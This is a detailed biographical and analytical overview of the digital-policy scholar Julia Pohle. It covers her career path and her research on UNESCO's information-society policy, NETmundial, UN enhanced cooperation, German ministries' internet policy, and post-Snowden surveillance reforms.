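# Julia Pohle: career and research, from UNESCO's information-society policy to digital sovereignty

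## Education, posts and current role

Julia Pohle is a German scholar of communication and digital policy. She is Deputy Director of the Centre Marc Bloch, a Franco-German research centre in Berlin, and leads a project at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center (WZB), a research institute in the Leibniz Association. Internet Policy Review's *Julia Pohle*, her author page at a journal she helps edit, lists among her subjects internet governance, European and global digital policy, and the history of disputes between states over global communication. She speaks at conferences about digital sovereignty, the claimed capacity of states, companies or individuals to decide for themselves about digital technology. According to re:publica's *Julia Pohle*, a speaker profile for the May 2026 edition of the Berlin digital-society conference, she was writing about the topic long before it became a buzzword.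 She is easy to confuse with Jörg Pohle, a data-protection researcher at another Berlin institute, who is often the "J. Pohle" in citations.

Much of her research deals with policy discourse, meaning the ideas, terms and arguments an institution uses to define a problem and justify its response. A ministry that treats the internet as a public good will look for different measures from one that treats it as a source of danger, even if both have the same facts. Pohle, Hösl and Kniep (2016) argued in *Analysing internet policy as a field of struggle* that discourses express how people already see a problem and also shape what they come to see as one.

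Internet governance is the making of shared rules, standards and procedures for running and using the internet. The political scientist Jeanette Hofmann, who led Pohle's research group at the WZB, defined it more loosely in 2005 as a collective search, with no fixed outcome, for a legitimate way to fill a worldwide gap in regulation. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, was still quoting her definition a decade later.

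In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, technical experts and civil society all take part in making the rules. The usual example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's names and addresses across borders. But as Pohle and colleagues pointed out, national or regional authorities do most of the regulating on data protection, competition, security and content. Pohle has studied both the international and national levels, researching a UN agency for her doctorate and German ministries after moving to Berlin.

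### Humboldt, UNESCO and the Brussels doctorate

Pohle took an MA in cultural studies, philosophy and computer science at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. She then worked at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris and later at SMIT, a Brussels centre for research on media, innovation and technology. The 2021 version of re:publica's *Julia Pohle* lists both posts without years.

In the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Information for All*, Pohle (2016) thanked "my former colleagues from the UNESCO Archives", four of them by name, so at least part of her UNESCO job was in the archives. The archives later supplied much of the material for the thesis, which examines how UNESCO arrived, between 1990 and 2003, at a policy discourse on the information society, a loosely defined policy term of the 1990s for a society shaped by information and digital technology.

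Professor Leo Van Audenhove of Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) was the project's main supervisor, and Professor Divina Frau-Meigs of the Sorbonne Nouvelle in Paris was the second. Pohle wrote that Frau-Meigs joined the project early and introduced her to international communication research, while Van Audenhove "took me on board" and gave her an institutional home. This suggests that the project began in Paris and was based in Brussels only later, though Pohle did not state the order.

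The Research Foundation Flanders (FWO), the public research funder of Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, funded Pohle's doctorate for five years. Counting back from the thesis, the funding must have started around 2010 or 2011. During those years Pohle lived in three countries, switched between four languages, attended five summer schools and travelled to fifteen countries for meetings and to discuss the research. She submitted the thesis to VUB for a doctorate in communication studies in the academic year 2015–16, and it came out in open access in 2016.

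### The WZB and its research group

By then Pohle had a post at the WZB in Berlin. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's research portal lists her affiliation there from 15 April 2015, some months before the academic year in which she submitted her thesis, so she must have finished the doctorate while working at the WZB. She also knew Hofmann's work before she finished the thesis, since she thanks Hofmann, among others, in the acknowledgements for inspiring, challenging or commenting on the research.

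Hofmann's group at the WZB was called "The Internet Policy Field" at the time. Hofmann had led it since October 2013, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*. Pohle wrote the 2016 essay there with Hösl and Kniep. The three presented their findings as collective work and credited four more colleagues, Benjamin Bergemann, Florian Irgmaier, Lena Ulbricht and Hofmann. The group studied how internet policy becomes a policy field of its own. re:publica's *Jeanette Hofmann*, from 2019, describes the group's subject as the institutionalisation of internet regulation at the national level. In practice, that means asking which offices, experts and legal powers a state acquires once it decides to regulate the internet.

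Between 2019 and 2021 the group's name changed to "Politics of Digitalization". Freie Universität Berlin gives 2013 as the start of Hofmann's leadership under both names, which fits a renaming better than the founding of a second group. The new name covers more than internet regulation in one country. For example, Marielle-Sophie Düh, a doctoral researcher in the group, works on digital sovereignty in the European Union and China.

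Hofmann's career explains much about the group. Her 1992 doctoral thesis was on the implicit theories behind German technology policy, so her interest in how policymakers interpret the world predates her work on internet regulation. She first worked at the WZB in 1995, in a project group on the internet as a cultural space, and returned in 2010 after three years at the London School of Economics. She has been a director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society since 2012 and a professor of internet politics at Freie Universität Berlin since 2017. She has also taken part in the politics she studies, as an expert on the German parliament's commission on the internet and digital society from 2010 to 2013. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, she also took part in the UN World Summit on the Information Society, the meeting that ends the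 period covered by Pohle's thesis.

The Weizenbaum Institute, a consortium for research on digitalisation in Berlin and Brandenburg, can be confused with the WZB, which is one of its partners alongside several universities (Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, *Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society*). Pohle was at the WZB when the institute began. She passed on the WZB's call for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers to staff the project, then called the "German Internet Institute", in a message to a mailing list (Pohle, 2017, *Jobs in Berlin*). She signed it from "The Internet Policy Field".

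Hofmann led two Weizenbaum groups, one on democracy and digitalisation and the other on quantification and social regulation, until 14 September 2022. A single group, "Technology, Power and Domination", began the next day. Ulbricht, a colleague from the 2016 essay, led it with Clara Iglesias Keller for its first year. The Weizenbaum Institute's annual report for 2025, *Jahresbericht 2025*, lists Hofmann and Iglesias Keller as the leaders and the WZB as the group's base. The group's researchers come from law, political science, political theory and sociology. They study how the use of digital infrastructures, above all platforms and artificial intelligence, changes power relations in society. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Technology, Power, and Domination*, they also study responses to these changes, including alternatives that civil society groups develop.

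According to re:publica's *Marielle-Sophie Düh*, the WZB runs Politics of Digitalization jointly with the Weizenbaum group, but the two groups' leadership differs. Pohle became co-head of the WZB group, while Hofmann leads the Weizenbaum group with Iglesias Keller.

The date Pohle became co-head is harder to establish. VUB's portal lists her as "research group co-leader" from April 2015, but this almost certainly joins a later title to an earlier start date. She had not yet submitted her thesis then, and two years later she signed her messages without any leadership title. The co-head title also appears in *Dr. Julia Pohle*, an undated entry from bidt, the Bavarian research institute for digital transformation. In May 2024 re:publica still introduced her as a senior researcher, but the organisers may have reused their 2021 text, which is almost identical, so the introduction is weak evidence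 that she was promoted later. Pohle was fairly certainly leading the group by early 2026, and probably had not been doing so for very long.

### The move to the Centre Marc Bloch

re:publica's podcast interview *Digital Autonomy with Julia Pohle*, published on 6 February 2026, introduces her as head of the Politics of Digitalization group. By the time she spoke at the conference on 18 and 20 May, re:publica listed her as Deputy Director of the Centre Marc Bloch and project lead at the WZB, and did not mention the group. Internet Policy Review lists the same two posts without a start date. She therefore probably changed roles between February and May 2026, though it could have been earlier if the podcast team used an old biography.

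The Centre Marc Bloch describes itself as a Franco-German research centre for the humanities and social sciences. It is named after the French historian and resistance fighter Marc Bloch. According to its *Panthéonisation of Marc Bloch*, the centre held a series of events in the first half of 2026 to mark his admission to the Panthéon in Paris. Its research areas include environment, climate and energy, the practice of critique, and the strain on European democracies, so Pohle, a specialist in digital policy, is joining the management of an institution with a much broader scope.

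The director is Jay Rowell, a political scientist from the CNRS, France's national research organisation, who took over on 1 September 2023, according to Centre Marc Bloch's *Life at the Centre*. Fabien Théofilakis, a historian from Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, is also a deputy director. He has held the post "on the French side" since September 2025, according to Centre Marc Bloch's *Fabien Théofilakis*, and Pohle is presumably his counterpart on the German side.

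Several other institutions still list posts that Pohle held before the move. The bidt entry and the VUB portal list her as co-head of the WZB group. The Brussels School of Governance's *Julia Pohle* and the academic publisher Cogitatio Press's *Editorial Board Members* list her earlier post as a senior researcher at the WZB.

The Brussels entry correctly lists Pohle as a Senior Associate Researcher at the school. She belongs to its Center for Digitalisation, Democracy and Innovation, in the city where she earned her doctorate. She is also an associate researcher at the CNRS Center for Internet and Society in Paris.

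### Co-authors and professional roles

Pohle has continued to publish with people from each stage of her career. She wrote a 2017 article with Van Audenhove on internet policy after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, and the study of German ministries with Hösl and Kniep. Düh appeared with her at one of the May 2026 sessions and works on a research project on digital sovereignty that links the WZB with the CNRS centre in Paris and the Université de Montréal.

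Thorsten Thiel, Pohle's co-author on the 2020 Internet Policy Review article "Digital sovereignty", listed the Weizenbaum Institute as his affiliation. The institute draws on seven partner institutions, so the affiliation does not by itself make Thiel a member of Hofmann's group at the WZB.

Her main editorial role is at Internet Policy Review, an open access journal. She joined its editorial team in 2020, according to an earlier version of the journal's *Julia Pohle* page, and was still an academic editor in May 2026. Hofmann sits on the journal's managing board. Cogitatio Press also lists Pohle on the editorial board of its journal *Media and Communication*, but with her old WZB title, so that membership may have lapsed.

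In 2021 Pohle was co-chair of the Communication Policy and Technology Section of the International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR). She also sat on the steering committee of the Internet Governance Forum Germany, the national counterpart of the UN's discussion forum on internet rules. She appears to have left both posts. Her re:publica speaker biography listed them in 2024 but not in May 2026. The later biography may have omitted them to stay short, but it did include two associate positions and an editorship. Pohle is also an alumna of the Global Governance Futures Program.

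## Archive and interview research on UNESCO

In her doctoral thesis, Pohle asked how some ideas about the information society became part of UNESCO's official position between 1990 and 2003 while others dropped out. She studied the drafts, letters and meeting notes behind UNESCO's published documents, because a text that more than 190 member states can accept shows little about who wanted what. Studies of policy discourse usually rely on the published documents.

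### UNESCO's mandate and the years between two debates

UNESCO is the only specialised UN agency with a clear mandate for media, communication and information. Its 1945 constitution commits it to promoting the "free flow of ideas by word and image". Governments can all endorse that phrase but disagree about what it requires. Some take it to mean keeping the state out of the media, while others take it to mean helping countries that have few media of their own.

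In the 1970s this disagreement became an open dispute. Developing countries called for a New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO), in which news and information would flow less one-sidedly from rich countries to poor ones. Western governments and media companies saw it as a pretext for state control of the press. In 1976, 33 media organisations, two-thirds of them American, founded the World Press Freedom Committee to lobby against such control. A commission under the Irish diplomat Seán MacBride confirmed the inequalities in its 1980 report, but left developing countries to do most of the work of correcting them. The United States left UNESCO in 1984. Britain and Singapore followed a year later, and UNESCO lost about 30 percent of its budget. For decades afterwards, its officials kept the term NWICO out of official documents.

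The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in two phases in 2003 and 2005, took up global inequality again, this time with a focus on the internet. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, was the main organiser, which reduced the risk of a second NWICO. Civil society and business took part in the consultations, but governments still made the final decisions. Pohle therefore saw the years before the summit as one of the last chances to watch governments negotiate internet policy in the traditional way.

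Scholars had written a great deal about NWICO and WSIS but little about the period in between. Pohle first worked on this gap as co-editor, with Frau-Meigs and others, of *From NWICO to WSIS* (2012), which concluded a research project sponsored by the Maison des Sciences de l'Homme Paris-Nord. The book covers thirty years of communication politics and examines what carried over from one debate to the other. Alan McKenna's chapter, for example, deals with the "right to communicate", an idea UNESCO abandoned because Western states associated it with NWICO. Pohle's thesis has a narrower scope, following UNESCO through thirteen of those years.

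### Tracing people and sorting arguments

Pohle combined two methods. The first was actor-network theory, an approach from the sociology of science associated with Bruno Latour. Researchers using it trace who did what and try not to assume who is powerful. Anything with a traceable effect counts as an actor, including a draft or a procedural rule as well as a diplomat. Pohle looked especially for "obligatory passage points", the people or offices that everyone else has to go through to get what they want. One example is an official who collects comments on a draft and decides how to work them in.

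The second method, argumentative discourse analysis, comes from the political scientist Maarten Hajer. Pohle used it to sort arguments into "emblematic issues", which stand for a larger problem, and "storylines", the short rival accounts people give of an issue. The "information gap" between rich and poor countries was one emblematic issue. In one storyline the gap would close as access spread, and in another the commercial internet would widen it. Hajer considers a discourse dominant once the central people in a debate think in its terms and have built it into an institution or its practices.

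Recordings of debates are the ideal sources for this kind of analysis. UNESCO has them for the plenary sessions of its two main governing bodies, but only member states' delegations may listen to them, so Pohle had to rely mainly on paper. Most of the internal files were still under a 20-year closure rule, and she needed special permission to read them. Many had never reached the archives. She found much of the material on the first and third of her three case studies in abandoned cupboards, after UNESCO's communication department moved offices in 2013. Emails from the 1990s survived only if someone had printed them out. She coded more than 200 documents with software, which gave her over 900 excerpts under 25 codes, and worked through many sets of handwritten minutes on paper.

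Between April 2013 and March 2015 she also interviewed seventeen people. Twelve were current or former UNESCO staff, including four former Assistant Directors-General, and the others had observed the debates from outside. Most interviews lasted an hour or two, and one lasted more than five. The events had taken place between twelve and more than twenty years earlier, and almost everyone told her some things off the record. She therefore cited an interview only if at least two people had independently told her the same thing or documents confirmed it. She used the interviews to reconstruct events and check her categories, but did not include them in the analysis of arguments.

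The rule protects against one person's bad memory but less against a view that colleagues share, and most of the interviewees had worked for the same organisation. Pohle also seems to have applied it loosely in places. She wrote that the French delegation stalled the internet text in 2001 because it prioritised another text, on cultural diversity. Her only cited source for this was an email interview with Frau-Meigs, who was also her second supervisor.

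### Three episodes

Pohle divided the period into three overlapping episodes and published separately on each. The first centres on the INFOethics conferences of 1997, 1998 and 2000, the subject of a 2015 journal article. Their driving force was Philippe Quéau, who became director of UNESCO's information and informatics division in 1996. He held that information is a common good, and that copyright exceptions for teaching, research and libraries should also apply on the internet. He chose many of the speakers for their ideas rather than their nationality, and governments could attend only as observers. This gave UNESCO's staff unusual freedom to try out ideas that governments might otherwise have stopped early.

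Even so, some ideas were dropped at this stage. In 1996 several member states wanted a world conference on communication and information for development, but UNESCO abandoned the plan in favour of more INFOethics meetings. Pohle suspected that officials feared another clash between rich and poor countries, but she had no document to prove it, so she raised it as a question.

In the second episode, from 1996 to 2001, UNESCO created the Information For All Programme to replace two older programmes, one serving libraries and archives and the other supporting computing projects in developing countries. Experts from the old programmes wrote the drafts, while UNESCO staff mostly coordinated. The experts added their professions' concerns, such as preserving digital material and teaching people to use information well. They also secured their future influence by giving the new programme an intergovernmental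 council of experts. They left out the INFOethics speakers' criticism of the commercial internet, which made the programme easier for governments to accept.

In *International information policy*, Pohle (2021) compared the founding of this programme with that of the library and archive programme in 1977. Both times, the political argument was about whether information is a public resource or a commodity and how to narrow the gap between industrialised and developing countries. The comparison is a useful addition to the thesis because it shows that the internet intensified a dispute UNESCO already had.

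The third episode was by far the most contentious. From 1997, Quéau's division tried to turn the conference ideas into a formal recommendation on access to the internet, or "cyberspace" as it was then called. The conflict began inside UNESCO, where the Director-General set up a rival task force on internet law in 1999. Its members accused Quéau's team of a "neo-communist and libertarian" ideology. Member states wanted the text to cover the use of many languages online, a popular cause that helped the more controversial parts advance. The final recommendation had four sections, on multilingualism, access to networks, the public domain and copyright. It failed at UNESCO's General Conference in 2001 and passed on 15 October 2003, with 62 votes in favour and none against. By then the draft had shrunk from 36 pages to seven.

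*The Internet as a global good* (Pohle, 2018), a journal article, returns to this episode with the same two methods. It presents the episode as one of the earliest attempts by governments at "Internet constitutionalism", roughly the setting of basic principles for the internet as a whole. The thesis ends its account of UNESCO with the recommendation, which the article places near the start of a history of internet rule-making.

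### The public-domain section, from draft to adopted text

Anyone may use material in the public domain, usually because copyright has expired or never applied. The first draft by Quéau's division, from August 2000, treated the public domain and the "information commons" as the same thing. Its definition covered works, software and technologies that people may use without infringing intellectual property rights or breaching confidentiality. Its examples included works whose rights had lapsed, facts, ideas, library catalogues, official information and information "made available by its developer".

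The drafters wanted this pool of information to grow. They argued that investors fund profitable research, which may not be the research the public needs, and that governments should therefore "broaden the proportion of global knowledge" in the public domain. They proposed tax incentives and subsidies to encourage companies to contribute, and a global "digital tax" similar to the economist James Tobin's proposed tax on currency trading. UNESCO's staff removed the digital tax in their first internal review, so member states never saw it.

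Member states received a preliminary report in December 2000, and 29 replied. Most governments supported the measures on languages and network access, but none gave the public-domain measures unreserved support. The most common position was moderate. Canada's UNESCO commission, for example, wanted better access to public-domain information and a balance between the rights of its creators and the interests of its users.

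Publishers objected much more strongly to this section, and even more so to the one on copyright. Two of their international associations complained to the Director-General and got no reply, so they sent the US government a paragraph-by-paragraph attack on the draft. In September 2001 the Motion Picture Association of America sent the US observer at UNESCO an email that began "HELP!". UNESCO then asked its head of copyright, Milagros del Corral, to soften the text. Another division worked with the World Press Freedom Committee, which had fought NWICO, to revise the passages on the free flow of information.

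The most useful criticism came from a supporter, Paul Uhlir of the US National Academy of Sciences. He told Quéau's division that its definition was too broad because it confused the public domain with public availability. A library book, for example, can be available to everyone and still be under copyright. Material is in the public domain only if people may use it without restriction. France made a related complaint at the 2001 General Conference, saying that the draft confused the public domain with intellectual property "in a way that is perilous for the latter".

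Delegates could not agree, and the Director-General withdrew the text, which was an unusual step. Quéau's division had not given in completely, and a version from November 2001 still warned of the "appropriation and privatization" of information that should be public. A new group of experts revised the text in March 2002. In April, the council of the Information For All Programme found it much clearer but still asked for work on the terms "public domain" and "information commons". In May, the International Publishers Association pointed out that a news article is not in the public domain just because anyone can read and print it online.

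In the adopted text, states should identify collections of public-domain information and make them accessible, encourage cooperation that respects "both public and private interests", and teach people digital skills. The term "information commons" and the call to expand the public domain no longer appear. References to open-source software remain only in another section and in the list of definitions. The text keeps one fairly strong measure, calling on states to enact "the right of universal online access to public and government-held records", subject to confidentiality, privacy, national security and intellectual property.

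Uhlir's criticism explains only part of this change, since UNESCO could have corrected the definition and still called for a larger public domain. The drafters gave up that aim because governments and publishers opposed it, so the final text is clearer but weaker than the first draft.

### Conclusions and the question of power

Across the three episodes, Pohle found that governments had raised hardly any of the issues that lasted. Most came from UNESCO's staff or from professional experts. Governments were much better at changing what UNESCO said about an issue once someone else had raised it.

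She also found that resistance grew as the outcome became more formal, even though the arguments stayed much the same. Conferences commit nobody to anything, and governments can adjust a programme later. A recommendation is not binding either, but officials can cite it for years to justify other policies. Pohle considered this the main reason for the growing conflict. She added that preparations for WSIS had made governments more attentive, and that the recommendation combined help for poor countries, which most states supported, with limits on commercial interests, which many rich states did not. These factors coincided, so three episodes are not enough to tell how much each contributed. Formality is still a convincing part of the explanation, since the public-domain ideas had circulated at conferences for years with little interference from governments.

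Pohle used two paradoxes from *Imagining the Internet*, a 2012 book by the communication scholar Robin Mansell, to explain why the two sides found it so hard to agree. The first is about scarcity. Information is expensive to produce, so strong intellectual property rights can encourage people to create it. But digital copies cost almost nothing, so free distribution can encourage creativity too. The second is about complexity. If nobody can control a complex technical system, it may be best to leave it to markets and further innovation. But the same system is decentralised, so users as well as governments can influence it and have a reason to try.

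Pohle added a third paradox. Digital networks are global and need a global policy, but any such policy will suit some countries badly, because those that are barely connected have different problems from those whose internet is already highly commercial.

On this account both Quéau and the publishers had a valid point, and a workable text had to treat information as both a public good and a commodity. That seems right, and it explains why a compromise was necessary, but not why it ended up so far from the first draft. Pohle described the adopted text as a balance of interests, not a victory for one side. Her own comparison of the drafts suggests otherwise, at least for the public-domain and copyright sections, where most of the concessions went to rights-holders. She also traced the disagreement to different traditions of thinking about technology and denied that it came from purely material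 interests. This is generous to the publishers' associations, which exist to represent their members' commercial interests.

Pohle's boldest claim is that small-scale dynamics and competing ideas shaped UNESCO's position "far more" than abstract interests and overarching power structures. There is good evidence for part of this. UNESCO's staff had no vote, but they chose the issues and wrote the first drafts of the recommendation. Experts largely designed the Information For All Programme. Procedure also mattered. Late changes meant to satisfy the United States and the publishers annoyed other governments, which had no time to consult their own experts, and this contributed to the text's failure in 2001. The United States didn't get everything it wanted either. It recommended deleting every provision on intellectual property, but UNESCO reworded some of them instead.

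Pohle concluded that the United States influenced the final text of the recommendation more than any other country, although it was not a UNESCO member at the time. The new Director-General, Koïchiro Matsuura, had made the country's return his main priority, and the US observer warned that "another international fracas" could delay it. Matsuura's chief of cabinet settled the last changes directly with a senior State Department official. In early 2003 Matsuura moved Quéau to UNESCO's Moscow office, and the United States rejoined in October, the month the recommendation passed. Most of the interviewees said that Quéau had to leave because of American demands, though Pohle found no document that proved it.

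Pohle explained this influence by the position of the United States in the network. UNESCO wanted the country to rejoin, so everyone had to take its views into account. But UNESCO was so eager to have it back because of its money and political weight, and a small country outside the organisation would hardly have had the same leverage. Actor-network theory makes this easy to miss, since its founders reject the idea that power structures exist apart from the interactions a researcher can observe. Pohle instead agreed with Michel Foucault that such structures exist, and acknowledged that she could not fully account for them with her method.

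The gaps in the evidence probably make power look less important than it was. Some files were missing, and informal and closed-door conversations left no written record. Political bargains are more likely to be lost this way than comments on a draft. Pohle's claim is therefore well supported on where UNESCO's ideas came from, but much less so on which contested ideas survived into the 2003 text.

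## Studies of how internet policy is made

Pohle also studied disputes that were still going on. For one study, she followed meetings online and interviewed participants within about two months of the last meeting, whereas she had interviewed UNESCO's staff more than a decade after the events they discussed. The drawback of studying ongoing disputes was that nobody yet knew how they would end.

### NETmundial and the "Digital Cold War"

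In June 2013 *The Guardian* began to report on documents revealing mass surveillance of phone and internet traffic, which Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied and passed to journalists. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, was one of the leaders the NSA had spied on. Brazil then hosted NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014 where governments, companies, technical experts and civil society were to agree on principles for internet governance and a roadmap for reforming it.

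Four weeks before the NETmundial meeting, Musiani and Pohle (2014) asked in *NETmundial* whether the event could bring the opposing sides closer together. Pohle was still in Brussels, and Francesca Musiani was a researcher at MINES ParisTech, a French engineering school. They saw a "very thinly veiled" aim of weakening American predominance. The US Department of Commerce still oversaw the technical functions at the core of ICANN's work, while other governments could only advise.

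Talk of a "Digital Cold War" had spread after a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in December 2012. The United States, Britain, Sweden, Japan and others refused to sign its final agreement, because a non-binding resolution could be read as inviting the ITU to take a bigger role in running the internet. Commentators described two blocs, one defending a free internet and the other seeking state control and censorship. The comparison wasn't made only in the West, and IP-Watch's *World Telecom Policy Forum* (2013) reported that the ITU's head, Hamadoun Touré, had spoken of a "new cold war".

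Musiani and Pohle objected that this picture grouped developing countries with authoritarian states. Many developing countries had few companies or independent civil society groups that could take part in multistakeholder bodies, so often only their governments could speak for them. These governments could want a larger role for the UN without wanting censorship. The picture also hid the economic and military interests of the countries defending the existing system. Musiani and Pohle warned that if those countries kept hiding behind "rhetorical iron curtains", the world might end up with many national and regional internets under different rules.

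They also thought the existing system was far from the multistakeholder ideal its defenders praised. The Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted at the end of the World Summit on the Information Society in 2005, made states responsible for public policy and companies responsible for technical operation, although policy and operation are hard to separate. It also led to the Internet Governance Forum, which could discuss any issue but had no power to make decisions. The United States kept its special position, though on 14 March 2014 it had announced that it would give up its oversight of ICANN on condition that no intergovernmental organisation took over.

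The point about developing countries is the best part of the commentary, because it explains a position that makes no sense in the Cold War story. It is less clear that the rhetoric was the obstacle. The commentary relies on other people's research and offers no evidence that delegates would have agreed more easily if they had used different words.

After NETmundial, the US government said that participants had agreed on "a shared vision for the multistakeholder model", according to CircleID's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement Concludes Act One of 2014* (2014). Musiani and Pohle had expected supporters of intergovernmental rule-making to reject any such result as common ground, because the meeting took the multistakeholder model for granted. DFRLab's *Internet governance interrupted* (2024) credits NETmundial with setting in motion the end of US control over the internet's technical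 functions, but the US had announced its plan to give up that control almost six weeks before the meeting. Musiani and Pohle suggest, more plausibly, that Washington was trying to get ahead of its critics.

Pohle returned to the subject in *Multistakeholderism Unmasked* (GPPi, 2015), an opinion piece on the NETmundial Initiative, a later project that took the meeting's name. She called 2014 a historic year for internet governance but argued that the initiative was shifting the battlegrounds.

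### Enhanced cooperation

In the dispute over the role of governments, diplomats borrowed the term "enhanced cooperation" from European Union law, where it describes some member states integrating faster or further than others, and put it into the Tunis Agenda. There it meant a future process that would let governments deal with international internet policy "on equal footing", without interfering in day-to-day technical work. The diplomats deliberately left the term vague. Some governments took it as a promise of a new UN body, while others used it to argue for strengthening multistakeholder arrangements.

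In 2013 the UN set up a working group to recommend how to put the phrase into practice. It had 42 members, 22 of them from governments and five each from international organisations, business, civil society, and the technical and academic community. The group met four times in Geneva and disbanded in 2014 without agreeing on any recommendations.

Pohle's *Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites* (2016) examined what had happened inside one such process, using documents, online observation and interviews. By "production site" she meant a place where people with different backgrounds jointly produce definitions, alliances and working papers, whether or not they also produce an official text. As in her UNESCO thesis, she combined actor-network theory with an analysis of the arguments people used.

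The group failed, and Pohle showed where it had split. One coalition, which included Saudi Arabia's delegate and some civil society representatives, held that enhanced cooperation had not begun because governments still had no official body for making internet policy. Another, which included Japan, Finland and other civil society representatives, thought that the Internet Governance Forum and similar arrangements had already achieved it. Brazil and the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, were in between. The coalitions therefore cut across the categories the UN had used to choose the members.

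The process also gave influence to people who were not members of the group. The group ran a public survey and received 69 responses, totaling more than 500 pages. Two civil society observers, Lea Kaspar and Samantha Dickinson, did most of the sorting, so outside comments reached the members only through them. Their influence was limited, though, because some members ignored the responses and drafted recommendations that suited their own governments.

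Pohle argued that the working group had achieved something even though it produced no text. She was responding to a common criticism that multistakeholder bodies are unproductive; some critics have dismissed the Internet Governance Forum as a "talk shop". The group's members had constructively discussed alternatives to a new UN body, including a platform where governments could share information. She also took the appointment of a second group with the same task, in May 2016, as recognition that the first had made some progress.

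This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing happens in such meetings, but it is less convincing to people who want the meetings to settle something. The UN could just as well have appointed a second group because the first had failed, and a friendlier discussion matters only if later negotiators make use of it. The evidence also comes largely from one side. Pohle cited three interviews, at least two of them with active observers, including Kaspar, who had helped to run the process she was describing.

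Pohle presented it as an advantage that her method could trace power inside the room without appealing to outside economic or political forces. But this approach may overlook the influence that money and staff gave some governments before the meetings began. Pohle herself noted in a footnote that governments that sent specialists from their capitals had more effect on the discussions than those that relied on their regular Geneva delegates.

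### The internet policy field

At the WZB, Pohle turned to studying national government. Jeanette Hofmann's project group wanted to know whether internet policy was becoming a policy field like environmental policy, with its own participants, expertise, disputes and responsible offices.

Hofmann and the political scientist Sebastian Haunss had already set out the problem in *Entstehung von Politikfeldern* (Haunss and Hofmann, 2015). They argued that new policy fields are rare because people have to both debate an issue publicly over a long period and establish that it is distinct enough to need separate treatment. Pupils, teachers and lessons, for example, don't make a policy field until there is a political argument about the aims and funding of schools. Haunss and Hofmann thought internet policy could still either become a lasting field or remain a part of several older ones.

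In *Analysing internet policy as a field of struggle*, Pohle, Hösl and Kniep studied how internet policy takes shape as a field inside ministries. Their main concept was "inscription", which means giving an idea a durable form, such as a strategy paper, an office or a legal power. A new office, for example, gives its staff a reason to keep seeing the problem the same way. Sometimes inscription preserves a conflict rather than the winning side's view of it.

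Their best example is the Interior Ministry. In 2002 it combined its responsibilities for information technology in one unit, mainly because of the feared millennium bug and the ILOVEYOU virus, according to some of the officials interviewed. But it left the technical powers of the police and domestic intelligence with its public security division. One division was now responsible for protecting computer systems while another had an interest in breaking into them, and they were still arguing more than ten years later. After Snowden's disclosures the ministry expanded both sides and put a joint director over the two new units.

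When the Economics Ministry created a working group on the information society in 1995, its officials disagreed about whether competition law was enough or the state needed an industrial strategy. The minister, Günter Rexrodt, considered both positions important, and the strategy paper "Info 2000" included both. The paper became a major reference for the Multimedia Act of 1997, Germany's first comprehensive law on the new technologies. After Snowden's disclosures, the ministry saw the problem mainly as economic dependence on foreign technology, and in 2015 it gave a new unit responsibility for "digital sovereignty".

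The study draws on organisation charts going back to 1995 and eight interviews with civil servants. The charts are good evidence of when an office appeared, but the reasons for creating it come from the interviews, which were anonymous and could not be quoted directly. The 2002 unit, for instance, followed both a computer virus and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the attacks may have mattered as much as the virus.

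Hofmann influenced this work. Her group was already studying the question before Pohle arrived. In the article on enhanced cooperation, Pohle credited Hofmann with the idea of treating multistakeholder governance itself as a "discursive artefact", a story that makes messy practices look coherent. In a joint conference paper, Pohle and Hofmann (2016) described policy fields as "sites of production", almost the same term Pohle used for the UN working group.

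Hofmann's and Pohle's contributions do not divide neatly into question and method. Pohle brought actor-network theory with her from her thesis, but Haunss and Hofmann were already citing Bruno Latour in 2015. Pohle also wrote the chapter on institutions and discourses in the group's jointly edited workshop collection, *Entstehung von Politikfeldern* (Bergemann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016).

Her two co-authors, Hösl and Kniep, later studied the same ministries again. In *Auf den Spuren eines Politikfeldes* (2020), they found that officials had come to treat the internet as worth protecting in its own right, alongside the economy and national security. They described the resulting policy field as only weakly autonomous. This conclusion is more cautious than the 2016 essay's and probably better, since both ministries still interpreted the internet through their older responsibilities.

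### Public outrage after Snowden

The ministries' reaction to Snowden was part of the larger question of whether public outrage had changed policy at all. Pohle and Van Audenhove (2017) edited a journal issue on this question, *Post-Snowden Internet Policy*, which contains their introduction and seven articles by other researchers.

The leaked documents showed that the NSA had collected communications from at least nine US internet companies, including Google and Facebook, through its PRISM programme. They also showed that it had monitored the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. In response, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, cancelled a visit to Washington, and the German parliament opened an inquiry. Brazil and Germany also jointly sponsored a UN resolution on digital privacy, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2013.

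The editors concluded that there had been no extensive change for the better. Many governments reformed their surveillance laws, but mostly to legalise what their agencies were already doing or to give them more powers. Some governments had discovered that their own services had benefited from the American programmes or used similar methods. The editors' main example was Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which critics said legalised hacking and snooping that a tribunal had previously ruled unlawful.

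Two of the articles tested this most directly. Stefan Steiger, Wolf Schünemann and Katharina Dimmroth studied German parliamentary and government documents and found harsh criticism of the United States alongside "stable cooperation" with it. Félix Tréguer examined France's Intelligence Act, passed after the Paris attacks of January 2015. He saw it as part of an international trend towards legalising secret practices, but thought privacy campaigners might use the new laws to roll surveillance back.

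So outrage didn't produce the limits that protesters wanted. It is less clear whether it produced the new laws. The attacks are an obvious alternative explanation in the French case, and governments might have legalised these programmes eventually without Snowden. The editors' statement about "most governments" also goes well beyond the few countries whose reforms the contributors examined. The remaining articles covered Russian internet policy and users' resistance to it, American debates about encryption, company privacy policies, and the effect of Australian security law on journalists. Priya Kumar's study of the privacy policies found that the nine PRISM companies and Twitter came to disclose more tracking for advertising, which shows that states weren't the only ones collecting data.

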